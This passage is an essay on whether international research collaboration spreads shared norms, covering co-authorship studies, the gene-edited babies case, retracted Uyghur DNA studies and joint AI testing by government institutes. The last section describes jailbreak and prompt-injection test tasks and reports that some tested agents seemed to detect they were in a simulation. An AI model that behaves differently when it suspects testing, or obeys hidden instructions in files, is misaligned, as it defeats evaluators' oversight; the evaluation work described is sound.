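The survey by Allum and colleagues may be most useful as a baseline. It closed in September 2021, about when the European Union began requiring applicants to its €95.5 billion research fund to confirm that they complied with a common code of conduct and had procedures to support it. In the survey, 47 per cent of the Europeans and 63 per cent of the Americans said that their institution had a written statement on research integrity. If a repeat survey found a large rise in Europe and little change in the United States, that would be fairly good evidence of convergence at the second level, home policy. The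 convergence would be due to conditional funding, since an institution needs the procedures to qualify for the money.

### Habits that pass between co-authors

Published papers show what researchers did, so they don't depend on candid answers as surveys do. David Kaiser's history of Feynman diagrams, the line drawings that physicists use to organise difficult calculations, is a well-known example. The drawings are easy to spot, so Kaiser could trace their spread between authors. *Tracing the Use of Practices through Networks of Collaboration* (Rotabi, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Kleinberg, 2017) quotes his finding that most physicists who took up the diagrams in the first decade had worked closely with someone who already used them. The diagrams still spread mainly through personal contact years after written instructions were in print.

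Rotabi and colleagues tracked something equally recognisable, LaTeX macros, in more than a million papers from 1991 to 2015. Macros are shortcuts that authors define in LaTeX, a typesetting program popular with physicists and mathematicians. An astronomer might define one for the brightness of the Sun. The researchers kept only macros with at least 30 users and more than 20 characters, because two people are unlikely to invent the same long string independently. When an author first used a macro in a paper written with someone who had already used it, the researchers drew a link from the earlier user to the new one.

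For a substantial fraction of the macros, a large share of the users could be traced back to a single early paper. The macros spread slowly. One took 20 years, from 1994 to 2014, to pass through six links. The author who passed on a macro had usually published more than the one who received it, as we would expect if senior researchers teach junior ones.

This is good evidence that co-authors pick up technical habits from one another, but each link is weak, because a joint paper has one source file and the second author may never have opened it. The link shows that the two shared a project rule, but it is little evidence of home practice. Rotabi and colleagues therefore also looked for authors who later appeared on a paper that introduced the macro to someone new. Pairs that included such an author went on to write more papers together than comparable pairs did. When the macro went no further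 than the second author, the pair wrote slightly fewer than comparable pairs. Even an onward link doesn't prove that the second author adopted the macro, because the original user may also have been an author of the later paper.

The researchers did not separate foreign from domestic co-authors. A macro is also easy to adopt and doesn't oblige its user to do anything, so its spread is more like that of the names in Centola and Baronchelli's game than that of a norm about releasing data.

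Co-authors sometimes use different names for the same macro, or shortcut, and must choose one for a joint paper. *Competition and Selection Among Conventions* (2017) found that younger authors tended to win when few readers would notice the result, as with macro names, while older authors tended to win on highly visible matters, such as the style of the title. Perhaps junior authors do more of the typing and senior authors intervene only when they care. Krasner found that power played a similar role between states.

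Data sharing, which is closer to a norm of conduct, has become more common in general. Cao, Dodge and colleagues (2023), in *The Rise of Open Science*, trained a program to recognise links to data and methods in 1.1 million papers in physics, mathematics and computer science. They found that more papers included such links over time and papers with links received more citations. A laboratory that joined an international programme in 2012 and shared more data by 2020 may therefore only have kept up with its field.

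Some sociologists expect this similarity even without joint programmes. Dusdal's co-author, Justin Powell, writes in *Building Capacity for Comparative and International Social Sciences* (2019) that the worldwide spread of scientific ideas and norms makes countries more alike, "as no country can resist global standards". That claim seems too strong, given how many scientists in the eight-society survey complained about differing standards. But worldwide spread is a serious rival explanation wherever partners and non-partners have changed together.

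### Why co-authorship is a poor measure

Author lists are a poor guide to who worked with whom, so comparing papers with and without foreign authors is a weak way to measure the effects of collaboration. At least half the respondents to the survey by Allum and colleagues reported having papers that listed people who had not contributed, though someone else may have decided to include them. Large experiments also inflate counts of collaborators. The ATLAS and CMS paper on the Higgs boson's mass lists 5,154 authors, which makes about 13.3 million pairs of co-authors, most of whom have presumably never met.

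Databases usually assign a country by the author's address, which may not be where the author learned to do research. In the survey by Ecklund and colleagues, 42 per cent of the scientists in the United States and 43 per cent of those in Britain were born abroad, compared with fewer than 1 per cent in India. Two colleagues in Houston, one trained in Delhi and the other in Milan, would count as a domestic pair, while a professor in Houston and a former student who has gone home to Seoul would count as an international pair, although they learned the same habits in the same laboratory.

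The content of a joint paper can also mislead. If papers with foreign authors mention ethical approval more often, that may be because one partner's national law required the approval or because the journal required the statement. Neither would show that the other partner now seeks approval for studies at home. We would have to read that partner's separate papers to find out.

Selection is a harder problem. *With whom do researchers collaborate and why?* sets out the hypothesis that scientists collaborate more when they agree on what counts as good work, because this avoids a common source of uncertainty and conflict. If that is right, partners will already have similar norms when they start working together. None of the surveys described above questioned the same scientists before and after they joined an international programme, so none can show whether the shared norms or the collaboration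 came first. A study of publications could do better by comparing each researcher's domestic papers from before and after a first international grant, and making the same comparison for applicants who narrowly missed one.

### Standards from European research projects

The European Union's research programmes fund thousands of cross-border projects, some of which contribute to formal standards, the fifth level of convergence. *Bridging Research, Innovation & Standardization* (2026), training material from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, describes two main routes. Researchers can work, individually or as a project, with a technical committee that writes or revises standards. Or they can develop a workshop agreement, which is quicker to produce but does not have the status of a European Standard. A count that combined workshop agreements with European Standards would have the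 same weakness as the VAMAS total, which combined drafts with adopted texts.

*Scoping study for supporting the development of a code of practice* (Radauer, Baronowski and colleagues, 2022), written for the European Commission, surveyed 2,200 participants in Horizon 2020, the Union's research programme for 2014 to 2020. It drew valid replies from 1,020 projects, or 46 per cent. Everyone invited had already shown some evidence of work on standards, so the replies cannot show what share of all projects did such work. The researchers then looked more closely at 40 projects, on subjects from olive oil to mobile networks, chosen because they showed elements of good practice. Technopolis Group's *Study on the contribution of standardization to innovation in European-funded research projects* (2013) covered the two previous programmes with surveys and six case studies of projects that had involved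 or led directly to new standards.

These studies explain how projects contribute to standards better than they measure how often this happens. Radauer and colleagues found that exploratory research and formal standardisation are hard to synchronise, and that researchers often know little about how standards bodies work. Projects need close ties to the committees that write the standards, because agreement among the partners is not enough. As with the graphene specification, a standard may appear years after the research that supports it, so a count taken when a grant ends would miss many standards.

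CEN and CENELEC also report that a growing number of the European Union's calls for proposals refer to standardisation. They suggest that applicants could, for instance, promise a "standardisation roadmap", which reviews the existing standards in a field and may propose future ones. A consortium that promises a roadmap to win a grant is responding to conditional funding. The roadmap may be useful to a standards committee, but the partners can write it without any of them changing how they measure things.

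## Cases in which joint research left norms apart

Few people write the history of a programme that left its partners' norms unchanged, so published histories cannot show how often this happens. Suppose 20 out of 100 joint programmes produce shared norms. If historians write about ten of those 20 and only two of the other 80, ten of the twelve histories, or 83 per cent, will describe shared norms, although only 20 per cent of the programmes produced them.

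Failures show whether years of contact were enough to make partners follow a norm when it became inconvenient. Collecting them does not correct the percentage, because journalists mostly report the scandalous ones, and partnerships in which nothing changed leave little trace.

The norms in the following cases protected patients and DNA donors, who were not partners in the research. These cases are a harder test than most of the earlier ones because neither partner necessarily loses anything if, for example, a patient signs a misleading consent form. By contrast, physicists at CERN check one another's work because an error would embarrass them all, and a laboratory can retaliate if its partner withholds data.

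### The gene-edited babies

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology (SUSTech) in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had altered when they were embryos. He had used CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place, to disable a gene called CCR5, which produces a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. The girls could pass the change on to their children, so this was *heritable* editing. The medical case was weak. The fathers had HIV, but doctors could already wash the virus from their sperm (Cohen, 2019, *The untold story of the ‘circle of trust’*). One of the girls did not have the change in both copies of the gene, so she would not have been protected.

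He Jiankui had trained in the United States under Michael Deem, a bioengineer at Rice University in Texas. Deem supervised him for three and a half years and published three papers with him, according to CNN's *Rice professor under investigation for role in 'world's first gene-edited babies'* (2018). In 2011, while working at Stanford, He Jiankui announced that he, SUSTech and Deem would start a joint laboratory to study genes that control immune responses. Deem also joined the scientific advisory board of He Jiankui's company. By 2018 the two had known each other for about a decade.

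Deem's part in the experiment is disputed. In June 2017 he was in the room in Shenzhen when the first two couples went through their consent forms. He told the Associated Press that he "absolutely" thought participants understood the risks. His lawyers later said he had not met anyone whose embryos were edited and "did not do human research on this project", as STAT's *Stanford Clears Three Faculty Members of “CRISPR Babies” Involvement* (2019) reports. But the paper the team sent to *Nature* named him as senior author, according to STAT's *American Scientist Played More Active Role In ‘CRISPR Babies’ Project* (2019). In 2022 STAT reported that he had regularly received data on the research subjects, which he denies. Williams's *The US Scientists Who Knew About CRISPRed Babies* reports that Rice carried out an ethics investigation and that Deem left the university in 2020.

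The formal rules on clinical trials of heritable genome editing were similar in the United States and China, and differed mainly in what could happen to someone who broke them. In the United States, a trial would need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has never given it. In China, guidelines issued in 2003 prohibited such trials, but Zou, Li and Tao (2025), in *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*, point out that breaking them carried no specific charge or sentence.

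Chinese and Western scientists disagreed more about laboratory work. In 2015 Huang Junjiu's team at Sun Yat-sen University edited discarded embryos that could not have developed into babies. Most Western scientists objected, while the Chinese bioethicist Qiu Renzong defended the experiment because nobody intended to start a pregnancy. Within five years, researchers had published more than ten similar studies, and Zou and colleagues think Western scientists have become more open to them. Views therefore converged somewhat towards the Chinese position, but nothing suggests that a joint programme caused this.

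### What a decade of contact did

Early in 2017 He Jiankui stated the norm against heritable editing at a small meeting in California, where he said that creating gene-edited humans before solving the safety problems would be "extremely irresponsible behavior". Five weeks later he applied for ethical approval to do so. The hospital named in the application later said that its ethics committee had never met to discuss the project and that the signatures were probably forged. In Checkel's terms, the California speech looks like role playing, since He said what that audience expected.

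He Jiankui does seem to have taken some American habits back to China, including what Bill Efcavitch, who sat on the company's advisory board, described to Cohen as "the best entrepreneurial spirit that the U.S. has." William Hurlbut, a Stanford bioethicist who tried to talk him out of the experiment, complains that American universities train foreign researchers without teaching them much about the ethics of their work. If Hurlbut is right, it is unsurprising that the norm did not pass from supervisor to student, since nobody seriously tried to teach it.

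The scientists who objected to He Jiankui's work had a norm about embryos, but apparently none about what to do when a foreign colleague was about to break it. Ryan Ferrell, who handled his publicity, counted about sixty people outside the study who knew or suspected what he was doing before the news broke. Several of them objected. Matthew Porteus, a Stanford doctor, spent more than half an hour telling him why it was wrong. When the Nobel laureate Craig Mello heard of the pregnancy, he warned him that he was risking the child's health and asked not to be kept informed. Cohen does not describe any of them alerting a regulator. Stanford cleared its three researchers, including Porteus and Hurlbut. Hank Greely, a law professor there, thought they had done nothing wrong but wished that science had "established a framework" to encourage them to do more.

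The norm about embryos may also have been vaguer than it later seemed. In 2017 a committee of the American National Academies concluded that trials of heritable editing "might be permitted" under strict criteria, which it called "necessarily vague". When one of its members, Alta Charo, asked He Jiankui whether he understood the principles, he said he had complied with all of them. Members of the committee deny that their report gave him permission, and it is hard to see how an unnecessary edit could have met their criteria. But because the criteria were vague, he could believe, or at least claim, that he and his critics held the same norm.

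### What the scandal did

Once the births became public, China changed its rules quickly:

- In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan. The charge was practising medicine illegally, as *Human genome editing*, an article on how to prevent rogue actors, recounts.
- In May 2020 China adopted a Civil Code with a new article under which research on human genes and embryos must not endanger health or offend ethics. *Governance of Heritable Human Gene Editing World-Wide and Beyond* gives its wording.
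- In March 2021 an amendment to the criminal law came into force, which made it a crime to implant edited or cloned embryos.
- In July 2024 an official ethics committee issued guidelines that again ruled out clinical research on heritable editing for the time being. Center for Genetics and Society's *China’s ethics guidelines* counts this as at least the fourth national version of the ban in recent years.
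- In May 2026 the State Council's *Regulation on the Administration of Clinical Research on and Clinical Translational Application* (2025) took effect. It covers the implantation of altered embryos, among other new techniques, and bars research that the state has prohibited.

Zou and colleagues attribute much of this legislation to the scandal. A scandal with no American involved would presumably have had much the same effect, so the collaboration between Deem and his former student doesn't explain the legislation. Foreign disapproval may have added to the pressure, because the news broke just before an international summit on genome editing in Hong Kong. But more than 100 Chinese scientists signed a declaration calling the research "crazy", so the norm already had plenty of support in China.

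In December 2018 the World Health Organization (WHO) set up an expert committee, which published a governance framework and a set of recommendations in 2021. The recommendations, WHO's *Human Genome Editing* (2021), state that WHO cannot dictate global policy. They include a confidential way to report worrying research, which might have helped the sixty people who knew or suspected. In July 2019 WHO's director-general asked regulators not to approve heritable editing, and Russia's health ministry then said that it would not approve an experiment a Russian scientist had proposed. WHO credits him with an early success, but the ministry also cited existing Russian policy, so it may have refused anyway.

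New rules do not always change practice. Borrell (2026), in *A couple paid more than $800,000 for a gene-editing therapy*, reports that a six-year-old girl died in 2025, seven days after doctors in Shanghai infused an experimental gene-editing treatment into her spinal fluid. Her parents had helped pay for the treatment's development. The hospital used a provision that did not require national regulators' approval. The researchers never reported the death publicly, and neither they nor the hospital responded to Borrell's questions. The trial was not a joint international project, and the treatment was not heritable, so it broke no ban on editing babies. But the case is some evidence that the scandal did not reform oversight in general.

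The 2026 regulation addresses some of these problems. It forbids charging research subjects and requires a hospital to suspend a trial after a severe reaction and report to the national health authorities what it decides to do next. But a hospital can still begin a trial with only its own reviews. It must then register the trial with the authorities, who can order it to stop.

### Moving research to where the rules are weaker

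He Jiankui's experiment is a poor fit for the term *ethics dumping*, though some people use it. The term means carrying out research in another country because its rules or oversight are weaker, but He lived and worked in Shenzhen, and nobody has shown that he or Deem chose the city to avoid American rules. He did consider something closer to ethics dumping in August 2017, when he asked an American consultant to find investors for a company offering "genetic medical tourism", based in China or perhaps in Thailand, where the regulations might be more favourable.

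John Zhang, a fertility doctor in New York, provides a clearer example. In 2016 *New Scientist* revealed that he had created the first "three-parent baby" by using a donor's egg to supply mitochondria, the parts of a cell that produce energy and contain a little DNA of their own. Cohen explains that Zhang did this in Mexico because the United States did not allow it. Mexico had no equivalent ban. In 2017 the FDA told Zhang to stop marketing the technique in the United States, but the two countries' rules still differed.

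It is less obvious whether Zhang did wrong. One could argue that he was escaping an overly strict law, since Britain allows mitochondrial donation under licence. WHO accepts that research abroad can be justified, and that patients may reasonably travel for a safe and effective treatment that their own country prohibits on religious grounds, but it does not accept going abroad to avoid responsible oversight. Zhang's technique was new and unproven, and Britain's licences come with the kind of supervision that was missing in Mexico.

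The main attempt to stop ethics dumping is the Global Code of Conduct for Research in Resource-Poor Settings, usually called the TRUST Code after the European project that wrote it in 2018. Under the code, visiting researchers should obtain local ethical approval even if they already have approval at home. They also should not do abroad what a richer country would prohibit, with narrow exceptions such as research on diseases that richer countries do not have. The San people of southern Africa, whom outsiders had studied for decades, published their own code in 2017.

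The European Commission applies the TRUST Code to research that it funds, and the *Nature* journals have encouraged authors to follow it since 2022. These endorsements are evidence that a funder and a publisher have changed their policies, but not that fewer researchers move their projects to avoid rules. Testing that would require counting such projects before and after 2018, which is hard because their organisers have good reason to conceal them. The Code also has little influence over private clinics that rely on patients' fees.

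### DNA from Chinese minorities

Partners may also agree on a rule and then differ over what counts as following it. In April 2019, *Human Genetics* and the *International Journal of Legal Medicine* published studies of whether DNA can reveal a person's appearance, which would help police identify suspects. The DNA came from Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in western China. The authors included a researcher at Erasmus MC, a university hospital in Rotterdam. Another author was Li Caixia, chief forensic scientist at China's Ministry of Public Security, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Two scientific journals retract articles involving Chinese DNA research*.

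In 2021, two journals retracted studies that used Uighur DNA because the authors could not adequately show that they had obtained the informed consent the journals required (Erasmus Magazine, *Controversial studies by EMC researcher using Uighur DNA retracted*). That December, *Human Genetics* retracted another paper, based on samples from across China, because of doubts about how the researchers had obtained consent. Three of its authors, including both lead authors, agreed to the retraction (The Intercept, 2021).

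A scientist in Rotterdam can read a signed consent form but can't easily find out whether the person who signed it felt free to refuse, especially when the police are involved. Radio Free Asia's *Retracted study was based on unethically collected Uyghur DNA samples, experts contend* cites a witness who said that the Chinese government forced Uyghurs and other minorities to register biometric data. Star and Griesemer praised standardised forms because people with different concerns can use them together. A consent form can work in the same way, which is a danger here because partners can cooperate without ever discussing what "voluntary" means.

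Yves Moreau, a Belgian computational scientist, was behind many of the retractions. He counted more than 100 papers on the forensic genetics of Tibetans and Muslim minorities with at least one author from the Chinese police, according to Retraction Watch's *Study of China's ethnic minorities retracted* (2020). Many of these papers may have had no foreign authors, so they are weaker evidence about joint research. Still, the journals' reasons are informative:

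- In 2020 a journal retracted a study because its authors had claimed approval from their ethics committee but had never received it.
- *PLOS ONE* withdrew a paper on several hundred Tibetans three months after Moreau raised concerns. According to the Brazilian magazine Pesquisa FAPESP, the authors' documents did not settle the journal's doubts about consent.
- In 2023 the publisher Elsevier announced the retraction of a study of Uyghurs and Kazakhs that lacked the necessary ethical approval.

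Publishers have mostly dealt with these papers one at a time. *China's genetic profiling research faces pushback from academic journals over ethics concerns* (South China Morning Post) reports that one publisher saw no merit in boycotting all research from a country, though several scientists resigned from an editorial board over the issue. Assessing each paper separately is fairer to Chinese researchers who obtained proper consent. But it is slow, as the publishers' critics complain in *Unethical studies on Chinese minority groups are being retracted* (Lewis, 2024). Retraction warns scientists not to rely on a paper, but it doesn't oblige a police force to destroy the samples or change how it collects new ones.

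### Who can set international norms

Tommy Shih, who studies international research collaboration with a focus on China, argues in *Navigating the Gray Zones of International Research* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2023) that scientists cannot solve such problems by themselves. Researchers lack the authority to set international norms, he writes, and governments have not begun the broad dialogue needed. He also argues that older declarations, such as the 2010 Singapore Statement on Research Integrity, rely mainly on Western norms and state high-level principles instead of concrete practices.

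Shih proposes that research funders take the lead by agreeing on a common code of conduct and requiring grant holders to follow it. He wants the code to focus on everyday problems, such as guest authorship and informed consent, because strict rules designed for rare dangers could prevent useful cooperation. In a Chinese-Swedish exchange programme, for example, evaluators found considerable ethical challenges in only a "low single digits" percentage of applications. This is reassuring about the applications, but they would not reveal work that applicants planned to keep secret, such as embryo editing.

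Shih advises STINT, a Swedish foundation that funds international research, and may be inclined to favour funders. His remedy nevertheless fits the history of the genome project, where delegates with no formal authority agreed on a rule and the main funders made others follow it. His claim about authority seems too general, since worm researchers and particle physicists developed norms that nobody had authorised. But those norms mostly governed what researchers owed one another. Scientists have less right to decide alone what they owe to patients or to a minority under police surveillance. Benjamin Hurlbut, a historian and William Hurlbut's son, makes a similar objection to letting small groups led by scientists set the rules for editing embryos.

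### Agreements at the start of a project

One reply to Shih is that partners can settle much of this before they begin. In 2009 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published a practical guide to investigating misconduct in international projects, with model wording for partners' agreements. The Montreal Statement of 2013 lists 20 responsibilities in cross-border collaborations, including discussing customary practices openly and agreeing on how to handle data, authorship and suspected misconduct. PRINTEGER, a European project on research integrity, advises that all partners should know their obligations and the procedure for dealing with allegations.

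Such agreements could prevent the kind of misunderstanding that Dusdal and Powell described in their own team. They might also have led the forensic geneticists to ask earlier how the police had obtained consent. An agreement probably would not have stopped He Jiankui, though. Rice said the work broke scientific conduct guidelines wherever it took place (quoted in CBS News' *Rice University investigates scientist who worked with researcher on gene-editing babies*), but both Rice and SUSTech said they had known nothing about it, and an agreement between two universities is of little use for a project that neither knows about.

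There is little direct evidence that these agreements work. No study appears to have compared projects that signed one with similar projects that did not. The best indirect evidence comes from programmes that can exclude participants for breaking the rules. Germany changed its data policy for three grants when it risked exclusion from the genome project, and LIGO and Virgo can expel a member who leaks results. The OECD guide and the Montreal Statement carry no such penalty unless a funder or an institution adds one.

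A funder could test the agreements by requiring them in a randomly chosen half of its new joint projects. Counting only reported misconduct could mislead the funder, because an agreement may also make partners more likely to report it. Suppose 100 projects without an agreement have ten cases of misconduct and partners report two, while 100 projects with an agreement have six cases and partners report four because they know whom to tell. The funder would see twice as many reports and might conclude that the agreement made matters worse, even though there was less misconduct.

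### Waiting for a scandal

Another reply is that visible failures produce rules without prior dialogue between governments. China's legislation after 2018 strongly supports this, and Checkel and Haas both expect people to look for new ideas after a failure or a shock. But these rules come after somebody has been harmed, and they tend to address the last scandal. China's new crime of implanting edited embryos, for example, did not apply to the treatment given to the girl in Shanghai.

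Someone also has to discover the failure first. The public learned about the edited embryos because a reporter, Antonio Regalado, found descriptions of the project in a Chinese trial registry. Many of the forensic papers were probably retracted only because Moreau spent years writing to journals.

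## Joint AI testing by government institutes

Governments that test AI models together are trying to agree on testing methods before a scandal forces them to. Their main forum is the International Network, which began in November 2024 and has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each takes part through an institute or government office that studies how AI models behave.

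The network was originally called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 its members met in San Diego and confirmed its present name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and a new mandate. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* links the change to the growing importance of scientific assessment. American politics probably mattered too. Earlier that year the Trump administration had renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* describes as a pivot away from "safety". Britain's institute had also replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name. All ten governments could still support measurement. Britain also became the network's coordinator, a role its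 AI minister welcomed in a statement from the science ministry, DSIT.

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a method for marking the answers. A testing set-up is everything else that can affect the score, such as the wording of the instructions, the limit on answer length and the program that finds the final answer in the model's text.

### The pilot of 2024

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same model, Llama-3.1 405B. Their experts met weekly and recorded their choices (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). They knew that good models already scored near the maximum on some of the benchmarks, but they mainly wanted to learn how to test together. The pilot was therefore an interlaboratory comparison, much like those VAMAS runs on materials such as graphene.

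One benchmark, GSM8K, consists of mathematics problems for schoolchildren. Another, SQuAD2.0, asks questions about short texts, some of which do not contain the answer.

| | Singapore | United Kingdom | United States | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, first result (% correct) | 89.9 | 94.8 | 96.4 | 6.5 |
| Mathematics, after correction | 96.2 | 94.8 | 96.4 | 1.6 |
| Reading (F1 score, out of 100) | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 | 9.4 |

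On the mathematics problems, all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Singapore and the United States used the same examples, yet their first results were the furthest apart. The institutes then shared their code and read the model's answers together. They found that the differences came from how their programs extracted the final answer and how much text they let the model write.

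Either problem can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. If a model writes "she has 72 eggs, which is 6 dozen" and the program takes the last number as the answer, the program will record 6 and mark the model wrong. If the length limit is too low, the model may run out of space before it reaches 72. After the institutes fixed the code, Singapore's figure rose to 96.2, which removed about 93 per cent of the variance between the three results. The British team had used different worked examples, which may explain some of the remaining gap.

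The institutes deliberately varied their instructions on the reading benchmark. The British institute gave the model basic instructions with no examples, and the Singaporean institute gave it basic instructions with four examples. The American institute asked it to reason step by step and spent extra time refining detailed instructions for this benchmark.

The scoring helps to explain why instructions matter so much. The F1 score combines precision, the share of the model's words that belong to the right answer, with recall, the share of the right answer's words that the model gave:

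F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If the right answer is "two weeks" and the model writes "about two weeks later", its recall is 100 per cent but its precision is 50 per cent, so it scores 67. A model told to "answer in as few words as possible" may score 100 without understanding the text any better.

The 9.4-point range came from a choice of method rather than a mistake in the code, so the partners had to settle it by agreement. The American figure is closer to what the model can do with expert help, and the British figure to what it does with little help. Which is better depends on the purpose. A government worried about misuse may want the first, while a company choosing software for its staff may prefer something like the second. The members discussed the advantages of each method and found it useful to report a spread of results instead of a single score.

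The American institute also ran a third benchmark, MMMLU, in fourteen languages. The model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili, but the worked examples were all in English, which may have exaggerated the difference. Members concluded that native speakers could help make such tests fairer, and involved many more of them in the next exercise.

### Ten languages and an automated judge

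The second exercise, in February 2025, tested whether the safeguards in AI models work in languages other than English. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the main part, which Singapore led. Institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts from English and tested two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and *jailbreaking*, which means tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards.

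Singapore ran the tests in every language, while Japan and Australia repeated the Japanese and Mandarin tests. A third language model then judged whether each response was acceptable. People who knew the language checked its decisions, using an annotation guide written by Singapore. If they disagreed with the model, their decision counted.

On average, people accepted 85.1 per cent of one model's responses and 73.7 per cent of the other's. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, especially against jailbreaking, though on privacy English did worse than some other languages. The report calls the models A and B without saying which was which. This kept attention on methods and presumably also helped the institutes avoid a dispute with a company over whose safeguards were weaker.

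The judge's ratings differed from the human annotators' on 18.9 per cent of responses in Japanese, 15.0 per cent in Telugu and 10.6 per cent in Mandarin. Disagreement exceeded 5 per cent in six of the ten languages. In the most common kind of disagreement, a response opened with a warning but then gave harmful information, and the judge accepted it because of the warning. For example, one prompt asked about running a DNA test on a lock of hair from a named man. The response described the condition the hair needed to be in and suggested consulting a legal professional. The judge accepted this, but the human annotator thought the detail encouraged the user to go ahead.

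A disagreement rate doesn't show how far the judge's overall score is from the human one. If the judge wrongly accepts 19 responses out of 100 and wrongly rejects none, its score is 19 points too high. If it wrongly accepts 10 and wrongly rejects 9, the disagreement rate is the same but the score is only one point too high. Institutes that want to compare languages therefore need to know the direction of the errors as well as the number.

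The human decisions were not perfectly reliable either. Most languages had few annotators, and some changed their minds when they saw the same response again. Vij and colleagues recommend clearer rules for borderline cases, more diverse annotators and several runs of each test. They also found that literal translation was not enough, because names, places and literary references needed to suit the language.

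Canada's institute found a more awkward problem when it marked the Cantonese responses. It had translated the prompts for readers in Hong Kong but judged the responses by the laws and culture of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt involved the copyright in T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*, which expired in Canada in 2016 but is still in force in Britain. The same advice about copying the poem could therefore be harmless in one member country and unlawful in another. The Canadian institute urged the others to take regional law and culture into account in future. If they do, the correct answer to a prompt will differ between countries even though the institutes share a testing procedure.

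### Agents that use tools

The third exercise, in July 2025, tested *agents*, models that can take actions such as reading files or sending email. The United States did not take part. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two strands. Singapore led one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the other on cybersecurity.

Singapore's strand used 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The languages were those of the second exercise without Cantonese and Malay, plus Hindi. There were three kinds of task:

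- a harmful request, such as finding a fake passport, which the agent should refuse
- an innocent request that led the agent to a file or web page containing a hidden malicious instruction, which it should ignore
- an innocent request with a risk the user had not noticed, such as posting a list of messages when one contains a password.

Drawing on lessons from the previous round, the institutes used two judge models instead of one and recorded more about each response, including whether it was comprehensible and free of invented details. They also kept the judges' decisions off the main annotation sheet so that people would be less likely to copy them. These changes show that the institutes could revise a project rule together, which is the first level of convergence.

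Agents were nevertheless much harder to test. Translators had to translate the tasks and also decide which parts of the simulated tools to translate. If a French task asks the agent to write to Marie but the address book still lists Mary, the agent may fail for a reason unrelated to safety. Some agents also seemed to detect that they were in a simulation. One, for example, agreed to generate false personal data and then advised using such simulations responsibly.

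On average, one agent behaved safely in about 46 per cent of tasks and the other in about 23 per cent. These figures are well below those in the second exercise, but the models and tasks were different, and an agent could also fail by refusing an innocent request. The judges also disagreed with people more often, in 15 to 36 per cent of cases for one judge and 23 to 41 per cent for the other, depending on the language. Disagreement was generally highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Both judges were usually more lenient than people, except in Mandarin, where they were stricter.

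Some disagreements came from different views of what an agent should do. For instance, annotators were unsure whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. Seah and colleagues recommend agreeing on such cases before testing starts. A common answer would help with scoring, but it would also be a small decision about medical privacy, on which the members' laws and customs may differ.

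The cybersecurity strand was closer to the pilot because it looked at how much the testing set-up affected the result. Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two models on two sets of hacking challenges. They started from the same settings and changed one at a time. Most changes had little effect. Neither rewording the instructions nor removing individual tools significantly altered the success rate. Going from five attempts at each task to ten did little to reduce the uncertainty.

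This seems to contradict the pilot, where small differences mattered a great deal, but part of the pilot's variation came from mistakes in code the three teams had written themselves. In the cybersecurity strand, the institutes shared software and checked that their set-ups matched before varying anything. Shared software may therefore prevent many accidental differences, but it can also spread the same mistake to every institute, in which case no result will stand out as odd.

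Testers in this strand also found that doubling the limit on how much text one model could process hardly improved its success rate, even though the model had reached that limit in about 81 per cent of its failures on the harder challenges. The limit had distorted results in the pilot, which made it a likely cause, but the model had apparently been working unproductively. The same model did worse when the testers raised its *temperature*, the setting that controls how random its output is, while the other model was barely affected. Fixing one temperature for all models would have been simple, but it could have put some of them at a disadvantage.

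### From exercises to written guidance

In February 2026 the Network published eight points of consensus, which UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists. (UK AISI is Britain's AI Security Institute.) In short, evaluators should:

- decide what an evaluation is for before they run it
- explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work
- choose settings that suit the purpose, such as measuring a model's best performance or its ordinary use
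- check the quality of their results, for example by reading transcripts
- describe each evaluation separately
- make the main findings clear to non-specialists
- report uncertainty and test under realistic conditions
- consider different languages and cultures.

The third point closely matches what the institutes learned from the reading benchmark, and the last matches the multilingual exercise. Others are so general that few scientists would object to them. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* announced the list in the United States and described it as covering automated evaluations, a narrower subject than the British version's title suggests.

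The Network also published five questions that its members and the companies they consulted had not settled: whether every evaluation needs a theory of how harm would occur, what evaluators should prioritise, what information they should withhold, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test a whole AI system instead of only the model inside it. Settling several of these would require trade-offs. For example, an evaluator who publishes a method for detecting dangerous abilities lets others check the work but may also help someone reproduce those abilities.

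The Network, also abbreviated as NAAIMES, issued more detailed guidance in July 2026, when it met in Seoul. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (NAAIMES, 2026) is a 20-page document for *third-party evaluators*, organisations that test models for governments or businesses. Its rule on comparability addresses both of the pilot's problems. Under this rule, evaluators should always mark different models' answers in the same way, but how far they standardise the instructions and settings should depend on what they want to learn. The members thus agreed on scoring but allowed different ways of prompting.

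Another rule protects evaluators from fooling themselves, much as blinding did for the gravitational-wave physicists. The guidance suggests dividing the questions into three groups. With 400 questions, a team might use four to get familiar with the model, 300 to refine its instructions and the remaining 96 for the final result. The team should not look at the last group until it has finished refining. NAAIMES calls these proportions a rule of thumb, since a very large benchmark would not need most of its questions for refinement.

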